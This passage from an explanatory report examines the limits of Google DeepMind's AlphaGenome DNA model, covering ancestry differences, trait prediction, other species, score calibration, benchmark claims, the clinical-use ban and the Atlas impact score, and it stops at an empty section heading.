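The researchers then used fine-mapping, a statistical method that estimates how likely each variant is to be the cause. Agreement was much better for variants with a probability of at least 90%. Close to the start of a gene, AlphaGenome's predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at about 0.75 in African American participants and 0.80 in White participants. The Caribbean Hispanic group had too few such variants to give a figure.

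The chance that AlphaGenome gives a probable causal variant a larger score than an unlikely one was 0.82 in the African American group, 0.758 in the Caribbean Hispanic group and 0.756 in the White group. If these figures are taken at face value, the model works best for a group poorly represented in the data behind it.

Sun and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the test. People with recent African ancestry tend to inherit variants together in shorter blocks, which makes it easier to separate a causal variant from its neighbours. The sets of candidate variants from fine-mapping averaged about 22 variants in the African American group, 44 in the White group and 53 in the Caribbean Hispanic group. Any good model scores higher when the list of causal variants it is tested on contains fewer mistakes. The explanation is plausible, but the study could not show that it accounts for the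 whole difference.

The clearest evidence that ancestry affects predictions from a person's full sequence comes from models trained on individuals. Li and colleagues trained on 50 Europeans and tested on 90 other Europeans and 89 Yoruba people from Ibadan, Nigeria. Training helped less in the Yoruba group. The benefit tended to fall most at genes where the two populations have different common variants or inherit them in different combinations. A model that relies on a harmless variant near the causal one will fail in people who carry only one of the two.

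AlphaGenome has not learned such links, because it did not train on individual genomes. It could still be less accurate for some populations if they carry more variants whose effects it predicts wrongly. The Geuvadis data would allow a first check, since they include DNA and RNA from European and Yoruba people, although only for one cell type.

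## Traits, diseases and kinds of DNA outside its design

AlphaGenome predicts molecular measurements inside cells. Google DeepMind did not build it to predict traits such as height or diseases such as diabetes, and has not tested it on some kinds of DNA that it can process.

### Where the outputs stop

A regulatory variant affects a trait through a series of steps. The table shows these steps for a hypothetical variant that raises body weight by making part of the brain less sensitive to a hormone that signals fullness.

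| Step | What changes | Does AlphaGenome predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | One letter in an enhancer | No, this is the input |
| Regulation | A transcription factor binds less often and the DNA becomes less accessible | Yes |
| RNA | A neuron makes 20% less RNA from a nearby gene | Yes |
| Protein | The neuron contains less of the hormone's receptor | No |
| Cell | The neuron responds more weakly to the hormone | No |
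| Tissue | The brain circuit that limits appetite is less active | No |
| Trait | The person eats more and gains weight | No |

The later steps depend on much more than the DNA around the variant. Many cells work normally with 20% less of a protein, so a drop in RNA may have no further effect. Some genes matter mainly during a few weeks before birth. A person's weight also depends on the food they can get and afford.

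Avsec and Latysheva wrote in June 2025 that traits and diseases often involve developmental and environmental factors beyond AlphaGenome's direct scope. Avsec, who leads Google DeepMind's genomics work, told Scientific American in January 2026 that predicting how a disease manifests is "an extremely hard problem, and this model is not able to magically predict that".

The environment also affects the steps that AlphaGenome does predict. Goldstone, the head of genomics at the Crick, told the Science Media Centre that the model's predictions of gene expression are not perfect because expression also depends on complex environmental factors missing from its input. An infection or a drug can change how much RNA a liver cell makes without changing its DNA. Identical twins with the same sequence get the same prediction for liver, even if only one is ill.

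In the Fortune article *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions*, Kahn (2026) reports that the AlphaGenome Atlas paper acknowledges a limited ability to capture genetic effects that act through changes in the levels of regulatory proteins. Suppose a variant halves a cell's supply of a transcription factor that controls 200 genes on other chromosomes. AlphaGenome may correctly predict the drop in RNA from the transcription factor's own gene. But it predicts the activity of each of the 200 genes from the surrounding DNA, which has not changed, so it predicts no effect on them.

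AlphaGenome 2 could partly overcome this, because users can describe the state of the affected cells by supplying RNA measurements from those cells. However, someone would first have to make the measurements.

One variant can also influence several traits. Li, the geneticist at King's College London, hoped the next version would give more insight into how one genetic change, or several together, can do this. A study of body size, *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, found two rare variants near the gene IGF2BP2 that both substantially reduce waist-to-hip ratio after adjustment for body mass index (BMI), but have different effects on other measures of body fat. Even correctly predicting what each variant does to IGF2BP2 in a given cell type would not be enough to work out this pattern of effects.

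### Changes to proteins

AlphaGenome predicts how much RNA a cell makes and how the cell splices it, but not whether the resulting protein works. In sickle cell anaemia, a change to one DNA letter replaces one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered haemoglobin can clump together and deform red blood cells. None of AlphaGenome's 11 types of output measures this kind of damage, so a low score for a variant in protein-coding DNA is not evidence that the protein still works.

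Google DeepMind released a separate model for such variants, AlphaMissense, in 2023. It estimates the likelihood that replacing one amino acid with another is harmful. It does not predict which symptoms a person will have or when they will begin.

The two models predict different effects, and a single variant can have both. A changed letter in an exon can alter the protein and also disrupt splicing, but only AlphaGenome would detect the effect on splicing. The overall impact score in AlphaGenome Atlas therefore combines both models' predictions.

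For common traits, most known variants lie outside protein-coding DNA. *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* discusses 94 variants that Locke and colleagues had linked to BMI in a study of 339,244 people, only two of which change an amino acid. This count is a rough guide, because some of the 94 probably just lie near the variants responsible. Later analyses linked genes near these variants to brain tissues involved in hunger, reward and energy balance. A model of gene regulation is therefore relevant to body weight, but AlphaGenome has too little data on neurons, among other cells.

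### Finding rare variants in UK Biobank

AlphaGenome does not predict traits, but its molecular predictions can help researchers find which variants affect them. Gareth Hawkes, a geneticist at the University of Exeter, tested this with AlphaGenome Atlas and data from UK Biobank, which holds DNA and health information on about half a million volunteers.

Rare variants have too few carriers to study one at a time, so researchers group the variants in a region and compare everyone who carries any of them with everyone else. Most rare variants do nothing, and including them dilutes the effect of the few that matter:

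average effect in carriers = share of grouped variants that have an effect × size of that effect

In a hypothetical region, 500 rare variants have five carriers each, and no one carries more than one. Five of the variants each raise the level of a blood protein by one standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. The other 495 have no effect. The random error in the carriers' average level, in standard deviations, is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of carriers.

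| Variants in the group | Carriers | Average effect | Random error | Effect divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 25 selected, including the five that matter | 125 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Only the five that matter | 25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

With all 500 variants, the effect is smaller than the random error. Selecting 25 variants makes the effect visible even though 20 of them are still harmless, but a study that tests thousands of regions would need a ratio of effect to error well above 2.2 to rule out chance. In the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, Hawkes compares the method to shrinking a haystack to find a needle. AlphaGenome's predictions only select the variants, and the evidence that those variants affect a protein comes from the volunteers' blood.

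Hawkes analysed whole genomes from more than 54,000 people, looking for rare non-coding variants that affect the levels of proteins in the blood. According to Kahn, selecting variants by their predicted molecular effects produced 22% more associations than the same analysis without the Atlas. In one region, this selection reduced the candidates from 526 to four. The variants Hawkes identified affect proteins including PLA2G7, which researchers have linked to ageing, and EGLN1, which helps cells sense oxygen.

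In a separate analysis, Hawkes looked for links between BMI and hundreds of millions of non-coding variants. He kept the 1% with the largest predicted impact and identified 19 regions of the genome. Google DeepMind reports both results together under "complex traits" in its short announcement, but the 22% gain applies to blood proteins. Protein levels are one step beyond the RNA that AlphaGenome predicts, and BMI is several steps further. In its longer announcement, the company presents the 19 regions as a guide for further research and does not say how many Hawkes would have found without the Atlas.

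Hawkes is a co-author of the Atlas preprint, so these results are not an independent test. Avsec told reporters that AlphaGenome works well for variants affecting splicing or promoters but can miss others, particularly in enhancers. If the model gives an important enhancer variant a low score, the filter removes that variant before the analysis begins, so failing to find an association in a region is weak evidence that none exists.

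The study of 672,976 people analysed height, BMI and waist-to-hip ratio in 447,461 UK Biobank participants, then checked the results in 225,515 people from All of Us, a US research programme. It found 51 associations with groups of non-coding variants. Of all its rare-variant associations, 97% were near places in the genome that studies of common variants had already linked to traits. So rare variants may be more useful for identifying the gene and the mechanism in a known region than for finding new regions.

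AlphaGenome 2 may help with that task. Gayoso and colleagues scored nearly 7 million common and trait-associated variants to suggest which ones are causal, which genes they affect and in which cells. They also report that the model can pinpoint causal variants in regions linked to complex traits. Its outputs are still molecular, so linking them to a trait requires studies of people.

### Why an association does not predict a person's trait

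An association is a difference between averages. For example, the same study found that people with variants that cut short the protein made from the gene UBR3 have a BMI 2.7 units higher on average. This is a large effect for a single gene, but the standard deviation of BMI is roughly 5 units. If BMI follows a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen carrier has a higher BMI than a randomly chosen non-carrier only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

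A rare variant also provides no information about the people who do not carry it. The study links a group of non-coding variants in the gene FGF18 to differences in height of up to 6 centimetres. If one person in 5,000 carried such a variant and the standard deviation of height were 7 centimetres, its share of the variation in height would be:

share of variation ≈ (1 / 5,000) × 6² / 7² ≈ 0.00015

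This is about 0.015%, so knowing who carries the variant would barely improve predictions for the population, although it would matter to the carriers. The study found that ultra-rare variants together explain only a small fraction of the inherited differences in these traits compared with common variants. Finding 19 regions linked to BMI therefore does not make it possible to predict a person's BMI accurately.

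AlphaGenome's scores cannot fill this gap because they are in the wrong units. A score of −0.223 means that a gene produces about 20% less RNA. To convert that into BMI units, researchers would need to know how BMI changes with that gene's activity in the relevant cells. They would also have to combine the effects of thousands of other variants and account for the person's diet, age and circumstances.

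### Other species

The current software accepts any sequence of the letters A, C, G, T and N (an unknown letter) that has one of four permitted lengths. Google DeepMind says it has not benchmarked some kinds of input, including DNA from other species, synthetic DNA, large structural variants and sequences padded with many unknown letters. The software returns tracks for these inputs that look like any others, but their accuracy has not been measured.

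Even with human DNA, the software can return a normal-looking prediction for the wrong place. This can happen when a researcher forgets to convert a position from an older version of the human reference genome, because one of the prediction functions does not check whether the original DNA letters the user enters match the reference.

A researcher can run pig DNA through AlphaGenome, but the model has settings only for human and mouse. With the human setting, a liver track in effect predicts what a human liver cell would do with the pig sequence. This may be close to what happens in a pig, because related animals share most of their transcription factors, but it is less safe to assume for more distantly related species. Most bacteria have no histones and do not splice RNA as human cells do, so several of AlphaGenome's output types would be meaningless for them.

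Tests of older models support this expectation. Maillard, Demars and Mourad (2026), in *Leveraging human-trained neural networks for cross-species chromatin regulation annotations*, applied Enformer and other models trained on human and mouse data to farm animals and fish. They compared the predictions with laboratory measurements, using a score that summarises precision over the whole range of recall. The models did best on a histone mark typical of active promoters, scoring 0.765 in pigs, 0.663 in chickens and only 0.238 in European sea bass. In pigs, predictions were accurate even for DNA that was not evolutionarily conserved.

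The models in this test predicted where regulatory activity occurs, which is easier than predicting what a single changed letter does. The pig result is encouraging for AlphaGenome, a more advanced model than Enformer, but it does not replace testing AlphaGenome directly. Maillard and colleagues recommend starting with human-trained models before training new ones on the species being studied.

AlphaGenome's developers also want to cover more species, according to Nature Asia, but AlphaGenome 2 still has only human and mouse settings. Fergal Martin, who leads a genome annotation team at EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute, told the Science Media Centre that models like AlphaGenome could eventually help interpret the DNA of plants, animals and microbes. Martin collaborates with Google DeepMind on other research.

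### Synthetic DNA and large structural variants

Avsec and Latysheva suggested using AlphaGenome to design synthetic DNA, such as a sequence that activates a gene in nerve cells but not in muscle cells. This use is demanding, and the model had not been tested on synthetic DNA. If a designer generates a million sequences and keeps the one with the best prediction, that sequence may be excellent, or the model may have overestimated it. The more sequences the designer tries, the more likely the model is to greatly overestimate some of them. Average accuracy on natural DNA can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on the chosen design, so laboratories need to test several designs.

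Structural variants are large changes to the genome, such as the deletion, duplication or reversal of thousands or millions of letters. The Atlas includes single-letter changes and more than 100 million insertions and deletions from population databases, but it does not cover all structural variants. Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* points out that single-letter changes alone cannot fully explain all genetic diseases.

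AlphaGenome's scoring method suits small changes better than large ones. If a person has an extra copy of a whole gene, their cells may make about 50% more RNA from it. If the extra copy were entered as an insertion, the software would keep only the highest predicted value across it, to line up the inserted letters with the reference. The expression score would then cover only the exons of the original copy and could be close to zero.

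A researcher could avoid this by building the rearranged sequence, running it separately and adding up the predicted RNA from all copies of the gene. This works only if the relevant DNA fits into one million letters. Many rearrangements act by moving an enhancer closer to a gene or separating the two, so the prediction would depend on long-range regulation, one of the model's known weaknesses.

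## What its scores and benchmark results leave uncertain

AlphaGenome produces thousands of scores for each variant but does not estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. Scientific American reported in January 2026 that the model can miss a variant's real effect and that Google DeepMind was working on better ways to report uncertainty.

### Order, size and confidence

Suppose three variants lower a gene's expression by 40%, 20% and 2%, and a model predicts drops of 8%, 4% and 0.4%. The model has ranked the variants correctly, although each predicted effect is a fifth of the real one. A laboratory that can test only one variant would still pick the one with the largest effect, but the predictions would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the gene still makes enough RNA.

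Neither the order nor the sizes of the scores show how far to trust a prediction. Testing that requires collecting many variants with similar scores and counting how many have the predicted effect. A score is calibrated if it matches such counts. AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's model for changes to proteins, has calibrated scores. According to EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, about eight in ten variants with a score of 0.8 are likely to be harmful. The scores come from rescaling the model's raw output to fit ClinVar, a public database of variants and their links to disease.

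An AlphaGenome expression score of −0.8 for a variant means the model predicts that the gene will make about 45% of its usual RNA. The score does not measure how likely the prediction is to be right, or how likely the variant is to cause disease.

### What a low score rules out

A variant with a real effect can get a low score, for example because it affects a distant enhancer or acts in a cell type missing from the training data. A low score should also reassure a researcher less if an effect was likely to begin with.

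For example, if 100 of 1,000 candidate variants affect a gene, a hypothetical model might give high scores to 60 of them and to 90 of the 900 that have no effect. Of the 850 low-scoring variants, 40 (about 5%) would still affect the gene. A low score would therefore reduce the chance of an effect from 10% to about 5%.

If earlier evidence has narrowed the list, 500 of the 1,000 candidates might have an effect. With the same error rates, the model misses 200 of these and correctly leaves 450 of the others unflagged, so about 31% of the unflagged variants have an effect. The model and the cut-off are the same in both cases, so researchers cannot assign a fixed probability to a score without knowing how the candidates were chosen.

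### Raw scores and quantile scores

The scores described so far are raw, and their scale depends on the type of data. Doubling the signal gives a score of about 0.69 for expression but about 1 for accessibility. Splice-site scores cannot exceed 1, but splice-junction scores can, so Google DeepMind tells users to divide the junction score by 5 before combining it with the other splicing scores. Google DeepMind also explains that expression and accessibility scores have a plus or minus sign, while splicing and contact-map scores give only the size of a change.

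The first version of AlphaGenome also supplies a quantile score, which ranks a variant's raw score against those of common human variants for the same track. A quantile score of 0.99 means the raw score is more extreme than about 99% of common variants' scores. This puts scores from different tracks on one scale. Common variants are a sensible comparison group because variants that do serious damage rarely become common.

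Researchers have used quantile scores to set their own cut-offs. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* kept only predictions with a quantile score above 0.99 or below −0.99 and called them "high-confidence". The filter is reasonable because the model predicts small differences even for variants with no effect. But a high quantile shows only that a prediction is unusually large for its track. The prediction can still be wrong, and in a track where common variants hardly change anything, even a tiny predicted effect can reach 0.99.

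Searching many tracks weakens such a cut-off further. About 1% of common variants pass it in any one track. If 100 tracks were independent, about 63% of common variants would pass in at least one of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The true figure for 100 tracks would be lower because real tracks overlap a great deal, but AlphaGenome has thousands of tracks. A researcher who reports only a variant's highest quantile can make an ordinary variant look exceptional.

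Google DeepMind recalibrated the quantile scores in June 2026, so the same cut-off may select different variants before and after that date. AlphaGenome 2 has only raw scores. A likely obstacle to quantile scores is that its users can describe new cell states with their own data, and each state would need its own background of common variants.

### Why no cut-off separates harmful from harmless

In September 2025, a user of AlphaGenome's online forum asked what quantile score a variant must exceed to count as harmful. A team member replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff," and added that calibration might differ between classes of variants and types of prediction.

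Even perfect predictions of RNA would not provide a general cut-off between harmful and harmless variants, because halving the RNA from one gene can cause severe disease, while halving it from another has no noticeable effect. A harmful variant in a sensitive gene can therefore have a smaller score than a harmless variant elsewhere.

AlphaGenome Atlas offers a partial solution in its overall impact score, AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI). Google DeepMind reports that AVI performs best in its class on many tests of identifying harmful variants. With AVI, users no longer have to decide how to weigh a splicing score against an accessibility score. Avsec described it to Scientific American as a "great starting point" for prioritising variants. That claim is about ranking, so researchers still have to decide how far down the list to look, based on how many candidates they have and how serious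 it would be to miss a variant.

### Predicted and measured effects at 15 regulatory elements

A preprint from July 2026, *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, tested whether a score means the same thing across the genome. It used results from saturation mutagenesis, in which researchers make every possible single-letter change in a stretch of DNA and measure each one's effect. The measurements, which another group published in 2019, cover 20,549 variants in 15 regulatory elements, each acting on a different gene.

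The author gave every variant an AlphaGenome expression score, then compared the spread of predicted effects in each element with the spread of measured effects:

spread ratio = MAD of predicted effects / MAD of measured effects

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of a value from the middle value. For effects of −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, the middle value is 0 and the distances from it are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The MAD is the median of those distances, 0.1. One extreme variant barely affects it. A ratio above 1 means that the predictions vary more than the measurements.

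| Distance from the start of the gene | Elements | Median spread ratio | Range of ratios | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.3 | 0.58 to 5.79 | −0.02 to 0.52 |
| 9,700 to 9,950 letters | 2 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.75 | 0.02 to 0.19 |

If these ratios describe real errors of scale, a single cut-off will keep some variants with small effects and discard others with larger ones. For example, if predictions were 2.3 times the real effects near promoters and a tenth of them at distant enhancers, a researcher might keep only variants that score at least 0.1 in either direction. That would include a promoter variant with a real effect of −0.05 (a drop in expression of about 5%), because it would score −0.115, but exclude a distant variant with a real effect of −0.20 (a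 drop of about 18%), which would score −0.02. Lowering the cut-off to 0.02 would include the distant variant, along with promoter variants that change expression by less than 1%.

The preprint found that ranking all the variants together by score was barely better than guessing. A variant with a statistically significant measured effect scored higher than one without in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The author attributes this mainly to mixing scores with different scales. However, adjusting each score for the spread of scores within its element raised the figure only to 59%, and with only 15 elements, that gain could be due to chance. The table suggests a simpler explanation, that AlphaGenome ranked variants poorly within many of the elements, especially those far from their genes.

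The model did better at the promoter of the gene TERT. The mutation C228T, common in several cancers, had the strongest measured effect of 777 variants in cells from a brain tumour. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it raises expression and ranked it 14th. A laboratory that tested the top 2% of the model's list would have found the mutation, though the preprint presents the result as a failure.

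### Weaknesses of the comparison

A spread ratio of 1, which the preprint treats as the sign of a perfect model, is a doubtful standard for distant enhancers. The experiments measured each element's effect on a reporter gene, outside the element's normal surroundings, whereas AlphaGenome's score predicts the effect on the natural gene. An enhancer may account for most of a reporter's activity but only a fifth of the natural gene's, which is about the median effect in the silencing experiments used to test Enformer. A mutation that halves such an enhancer's activity could halve the reporter's RNA but lower the natural gene's by only 10%. On a natural-log scale, these effects are −0.69 and −0.11, so a perfect prediction for the natural gene would give a ratio of about 0.15, close to the 0.10 that the preprint counts as a severe error.

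For each variant, the author took the largest predicted change among about 400 tracks, while each experiment used a single cell line. Picking the largest value tends to widen the predicted spread, which raises the ratio and may explain part of the excess near promoters. Random measurement error widens the measured spread and lowers the ratio. The author acknowledges in the preprint that reporters can differ from natural genes and that the cell types do not match exactly.

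Only five of the 15 elements are more than 10,000 letters from their genes. Across all 15, the spread ratio falls strongly with distance (correlation −0.80), but this is mainly because promoters differ from the other elements. The five distant elements show practically no trend. The farthest, 335,000 letters from MYC, has a ratio of 0.20, while one 123,000 letters from SORT1 has a ratio of 0.03.

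The preprint has one author, who had no outside funding and no affiliation with Google DeepMind. The author produced the data on 17 July 2026, submitted the manuscript the next day, and released the scores and code, so others can check the analysis. The direction of the result agrees with other evidence that AlphaGenome underestimates distant regulation, but the figures of 2.3 and 0.1 depend too much on the study's design to serve as correction factors. The advice to compare a variant first with others in the same element is sensible, although the preprint could not show that this improves detection.

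### Attempts to measure uncertainty

One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and see how much their predictions differ. AlphaGenome's users normally run only one model, the "student". For AlphaGenome 2, Gayoso and colleagues trained the student on the average prediction of eight earlier models, its "teachers". The student's output therefore doesn't show how much the teachers disagreed. An average of −0.2 could come from eight teachers that all predicted about −0.2, or from four that predicted −0.4 and four that predicted no change.

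Publishing how much the eight teacher models disagree would help, but their agreement would not prove that a prediction is accurate. They learned from the same experiments, so they can all reproduce the same measurement error. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) notes that different methods for estimating uncertainty can give values in different ranges for the same data and task. The study therefore examined whether the methods picked out the same samples as uncertain, instead of comparing the values directly. An uncertainty estimate for AlphaGenome would need calibration against experiments before users could read it as a probability.

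AlphaGenome 2 labels tracks as measured or inferred, which gives users some information about reliability. But each label applies to a whole track, so well-supported and doubtful variant predictions for the same track have the same label.

### The result in 25 of 26 tests

The best-known evidence for AlphaGenome's accuracy is that it matched or beat existing models in 25 of 26 variant tests, as Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026) reports. In June 2025, Avsec and Latysheva had put that figure at 24 of 26 and said the model beat existing ones in 22 of 24 tests of predicting tracks from a single sequence.

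Each test compared AlphaGenome with the best outside model for that task, which could be a specialised one. This is a demanding comparison because the best outside model can differ from task to task. The result is good evidence that researchers can replace a collection of specialised programs with one model and lose little accuracy on these tasks.

The count doesn't show the margins, and "matched or exceeded" combines ties with clear wins. A model that led by 0.01 in 25 tests and trailed by 0.20 in the last would also score 25 of 26, although its average lead would be only 0.002. AlphaGenome's margins vary, and its 14% lead over the splicing tool Pangolin in one test counts the same as a tie.

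A model can also beat its rivals and still be inaccurate. If guessing scores 0.50, a model with 0.56 beats a rival with 0.55, but neither is much use for choosing variants. Small gaps may also be due to the particular examples tested. Bjerregaard and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each main result in their own benchmark, which helps readers judge whether this is the case. These intervals apply to a model's average performance, so they don't show how far to trust its score for a single variant.

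The number of wins also depends on which tests were chosen. If several tests use similar data, one strength can produce several wins. Google DeepMind concentrated on single variants, so the number of wins doesn't measure how well AlphaGenome handles personal genomes.

### How outside scientists read the result

Xianghua Li of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that on each prediction AlphaGenome performs "as well as the best existing tools, but not better". Li saw its main achievement as making many predictions at once and said that it had uncovered nothing new about genes or biology. Li's comparison with existing tools fits the tests that ended in near ties, but it is too harsh overall. AlphaGenome beat Pangolin by a substantial margin in one splicing test, and Bjerregaard and colleagues later found it clearly ahead of its competitors at predicting differences between two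 cell lines.

David Kelley, a principal investigator at Calico Life Sciences, told Scientific American that the model was "incremental but real progress." Kelley thought it had advanced the field a little on the best evaluations available, and considered the long input a major engineering breakthrough. Calico belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Kelley had worked with AlphaGenome's developers on an earlier model, though not on this one. These ties might have made Kelley more generous, so the restrained verdict is more persuasive. Of the three readings, Kelley's fits the published margins best.

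Aldo Faisal, who co-directs a school of AI research at Imperial College London and declared no financial conflicts, was more concerned with how far to trust the tests. He told the Science Media Centre that the results were "promising rather than final" until more groups had reproduced them and robust, pre-specified evaluation panels existed. In a pre-specified panel, researchers fix the variants, the scoring method and the measure of success before they see results.

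Fixing the method in advance is especially important for AlphaGenome because users can combine its thousands of scores in many ways. The July preprint used the largest change across tracks, while the neuron study averaged changes across cell types and kinds of output. Both choices are defensible, but they favour different variants. If researchers try several combinations and report only the most successful one, the result will partly reflect luck.

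Since January 2026, several groups have tested AlphaGenome on their own data. Their results broaden the evidence, but the groups investigated new questions instead of repeating the original 26 tests. Bjerregaard and colleagues released their benchmark after AlphaGenome came out, so it was not pre-specified for that model. It could become a fixed panel for later models if their developers do not tune them to it.

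## Use in diagnosis and patient care

AlphaGenome could contribute to medicine in three ways. Researchers can use it to study disease, for example to work out how a known mutation acts, as with the TAL1 mutations in leukaemia. Geneticists can use it to choose which of a patient's variants to test in the laboratory when doctors cannot explain the patient's illness. A doctor could also rely on a prediction to make a decision about a patient, such as a diagnosis or a change of treatment.

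Mistakes can do more harm in diagnosis than in research. A false lead in research wastes time, but later experiments will usually expose it. If geneticists choose the wrong variant to test, they lose an experiment and the case stays unsolved. A wrong diagnosis can harm the patient directly, because doctors may give the wrong treatment and stop looking for the real cause. Relatives may also base decisions about surgery or pregnancy on the diagnosis.

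In its June 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind said AlphaGenome's predictions were for research only and that it had not designed or validated the model for direct clinical purposes. Since then, researchers have used AlphaGenome to help solve a rare disease case and to study a blood-group gene. Neither project measured how often its predictions would be correct for patients.

### What the terms of use forbid

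The company also made the restriction a legal condition. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), dated the day of the announcement, applied to the online version. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) followed in December and cover the version that researchers can download. Under both, users may not use the model or its output for clinical purposes, rely on it for medical advice, or use it to make decisions that affect people's well-being, such as those in healthcare. Users also must not allow others to break these rules, so a university researcher may not pass scores to a hospital for clinical use.

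Both documents describe the model and its output as "not intended, validated, or approved for clinical use". The intended use is what the company built the model for, validation means measuring how well the model works for a particular purpose, and approval is a regulator's permission.

Of the three, only validation is a scientific matter. The statement that nobody has validated the model means that evidence is missing, not that the model failed a test. AlphaGenome might be accurate enough for some medical tasks and far too inaccurate for others.

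Readers cannot infer the model's accuracy from the ban on medical use, because a company can forbid such use of even an excellent model to avoid legal risk. The same terms limit Google's total liability to $500 and make users solely responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose. Google could set these conditions whatever the model's accuracy.

According to Google DeepMind's documentation for AlphaGenome 2, the current terms allow researchers to use the online model's output and the scores in AlphaGenome Atlas only for non-commercial research. They may not use either to train machine-learning models or for clinical decision-making. Companies can get access to AlphaGenome through Google Cloud, and in September 2026 Google DeepMind promised a commercial licence for the Atlas "soon". A licence would not replace clinical validation, however. Google DeepMind states in a notice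 below its Atlas announcement that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use".

It is less clear how the ban applies to unsolved cases. The 2025 wording, "clinical purposes", could cover any work done to diagnose a patient, including choosing which variants to test. The current summary mentions only clinical decision-making, which is narrower. According to Kahn, the Atlas paper describes the resource as a research tool that can form only part of the evidence behind a clinical diagnosis, so the company evidently accepts some use of it in diagnosis. A finding from research on a patient's DNA can also end up in that patient's medical record.

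### Whether doctors could rely on the predictions

The journal's press release for the January 2026 *Nature* paper suggested that AlphaGenome could improve genetic testing, Nature Asia reported. But Xianghua Li of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that current AI models are still not reliable enough for patient care in important medical tasks, and that some of the supposedly best tools often overstate the risks of certain genetic changes.

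Li named no tools and gave no figures, so this is an expert's judgement of a whole class of programs, not a measurement of AlphaGenome. Such overstatement can arise, as is well known, because doctors looking for the cause of an illness sequence more ill people than healthy ones. Suppose 1,000 people carry a variant and 100 of them are ill. If doctors sequence the DNA of 80 of the ill carriers but only 20 of the 900 healthy ones, 80% of the carriers in their records are ill, compared with 10% of all carriers. A program trained on those records will rate the variant as far more dangerous than it is.

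AlphaGenome was trained on laboratory measurements rather than disease records, so its molecular predictions do not have the bias found in those records. That bias can still enter when someone uses a patient database to decide which scores count as harmful.

Marc Mansour, the haematologist behind the TAL1 work, told The New York Times that his group still needed to do laboratory work. Unlike the effects of the mutations near TAL1, those of a newly discovered mutation are unknown, so the prediction is a hypothesis about which gene's activity changes, in which cells and in which direction. Google DeepMind's Atlas announcement thanks Mansour among the people who gave technical support and feedback.

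Patients' cells may also differ from the cells used to produce the training data. Kwon and colleagues point out that the training data came mainly from reference cell lines and healthy tissue. A mutation in a tumour can connect an enhancer to a gene it does not normally control, and a model trained on few such cases may miss the effect. Kwon and colleagues also note that AlphaGenome's good results on variants linked to expression across a population do not necessarily apply to an individual patient's variants. They call for more validation before clinical use and suggest further training on data from patients or disease models.

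Lluís Montoliu, a research professor at Spain's National Biotechnology Centre, made the strongest argument for using the predictions in diagnosis. Some mutations, such as those near TAL1, cause disease from outside the gene they affect, so a test that covers only genes will miss them. Montoliu expected AlphaGenome to help identify the regulatory DNA where such mutations occur, and told Science Media Centre Spain that the model's information must be "carefully considered and analyzed" in genetic diagnosis.

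Li and Montoliu disagree less than it might seem, because Montoliu was mainly concerned with where to look for a cause and Li with whether to act on the result. If half of the variants that a program selects turn out to be harmless, the program could still be very useful to a laboratory that tests each one, but a doctor could not responsibly base a diagnosis on it alone. Montoliu was too optimistic in expecting the model to find regulatory elements efficiently in any stretch of the genome, because it can miss the effects of variants in enhancers, especially distant ones.

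### The Atlas impact score

Until September 2026, looking up a variant in AlphaGenome required some programming. About 9,000 researchers had used the online version this way. With AlphaGenome Atlas, anyone doing non-commercial research can search for a variant in a web browser. Each variant has about 27,000 predictions on average, far too many to read for every variant in a patient's genome. The overall impact score, AVI, condenses them into one number.

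AVI takes into account the predictions of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense, and how well evolution has conserved the DNA. The contributions from these sources add up to the score, and the website shows each one. A geneticist can therefore see whether a variant ranks highly because of splicing, for example, or because of a change to a protein.

The scale is a ranking. Kahn reports that a score of 10 puts a variant among the 10% with the most impact, and that a score of 30 puts it among the top one in a thousand. Both values fit this formula:

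AVI = −10 × log₁₀(share of variants that rank at least as high)

A score of 20 would then mean the top 1%. About nine million of all possible single-letter changes would score 30 or more. If the roughly 4.5 million variants in a patient's genome were typical of all possible changes, about 4,500 would reach that level. The real number is probably much lower, because evolution tends to remove damaging variants from the population. Even so, a score of 30 is not enough to make a diagnosis. The score is also not based on the patient's symptoms, and a variant that badly disrupts a gene needed only in the eye would not explain a patient's epilepsy.

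The Atlas paper includes a test close to real diagnostic work. The GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare genetic disorders, supplied cases it had already solved. The researchers ranked each patient's candidate variants by AVI and checked the position of the known cause. It was in the top 50 in 29.5% of cases with AVI, compared with 12.5% with CADD, an older score for ranking variants across the genome.

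For every 200 such patients, AVI would rank the cause among its top 50 variants in 59 patients, and CADD would do so in 25. This large improvement supports using AVI to help choose variants for testing. But for the other 141 patients, testing AVI's top 50 would not find the cause. Fifty variants are also too many for most laboratories to test for one patient, so geneticists would still need to narrow the list using the patient's symptoms and the parents' DNA.

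In solved cases, the list is also known to contain the cause. The ranking for an unsolved case would still have a top 50, even though the cause might be a large structural variant that the Atlas does not cover, or might not be genetic at all.

### Cautions from September 2026

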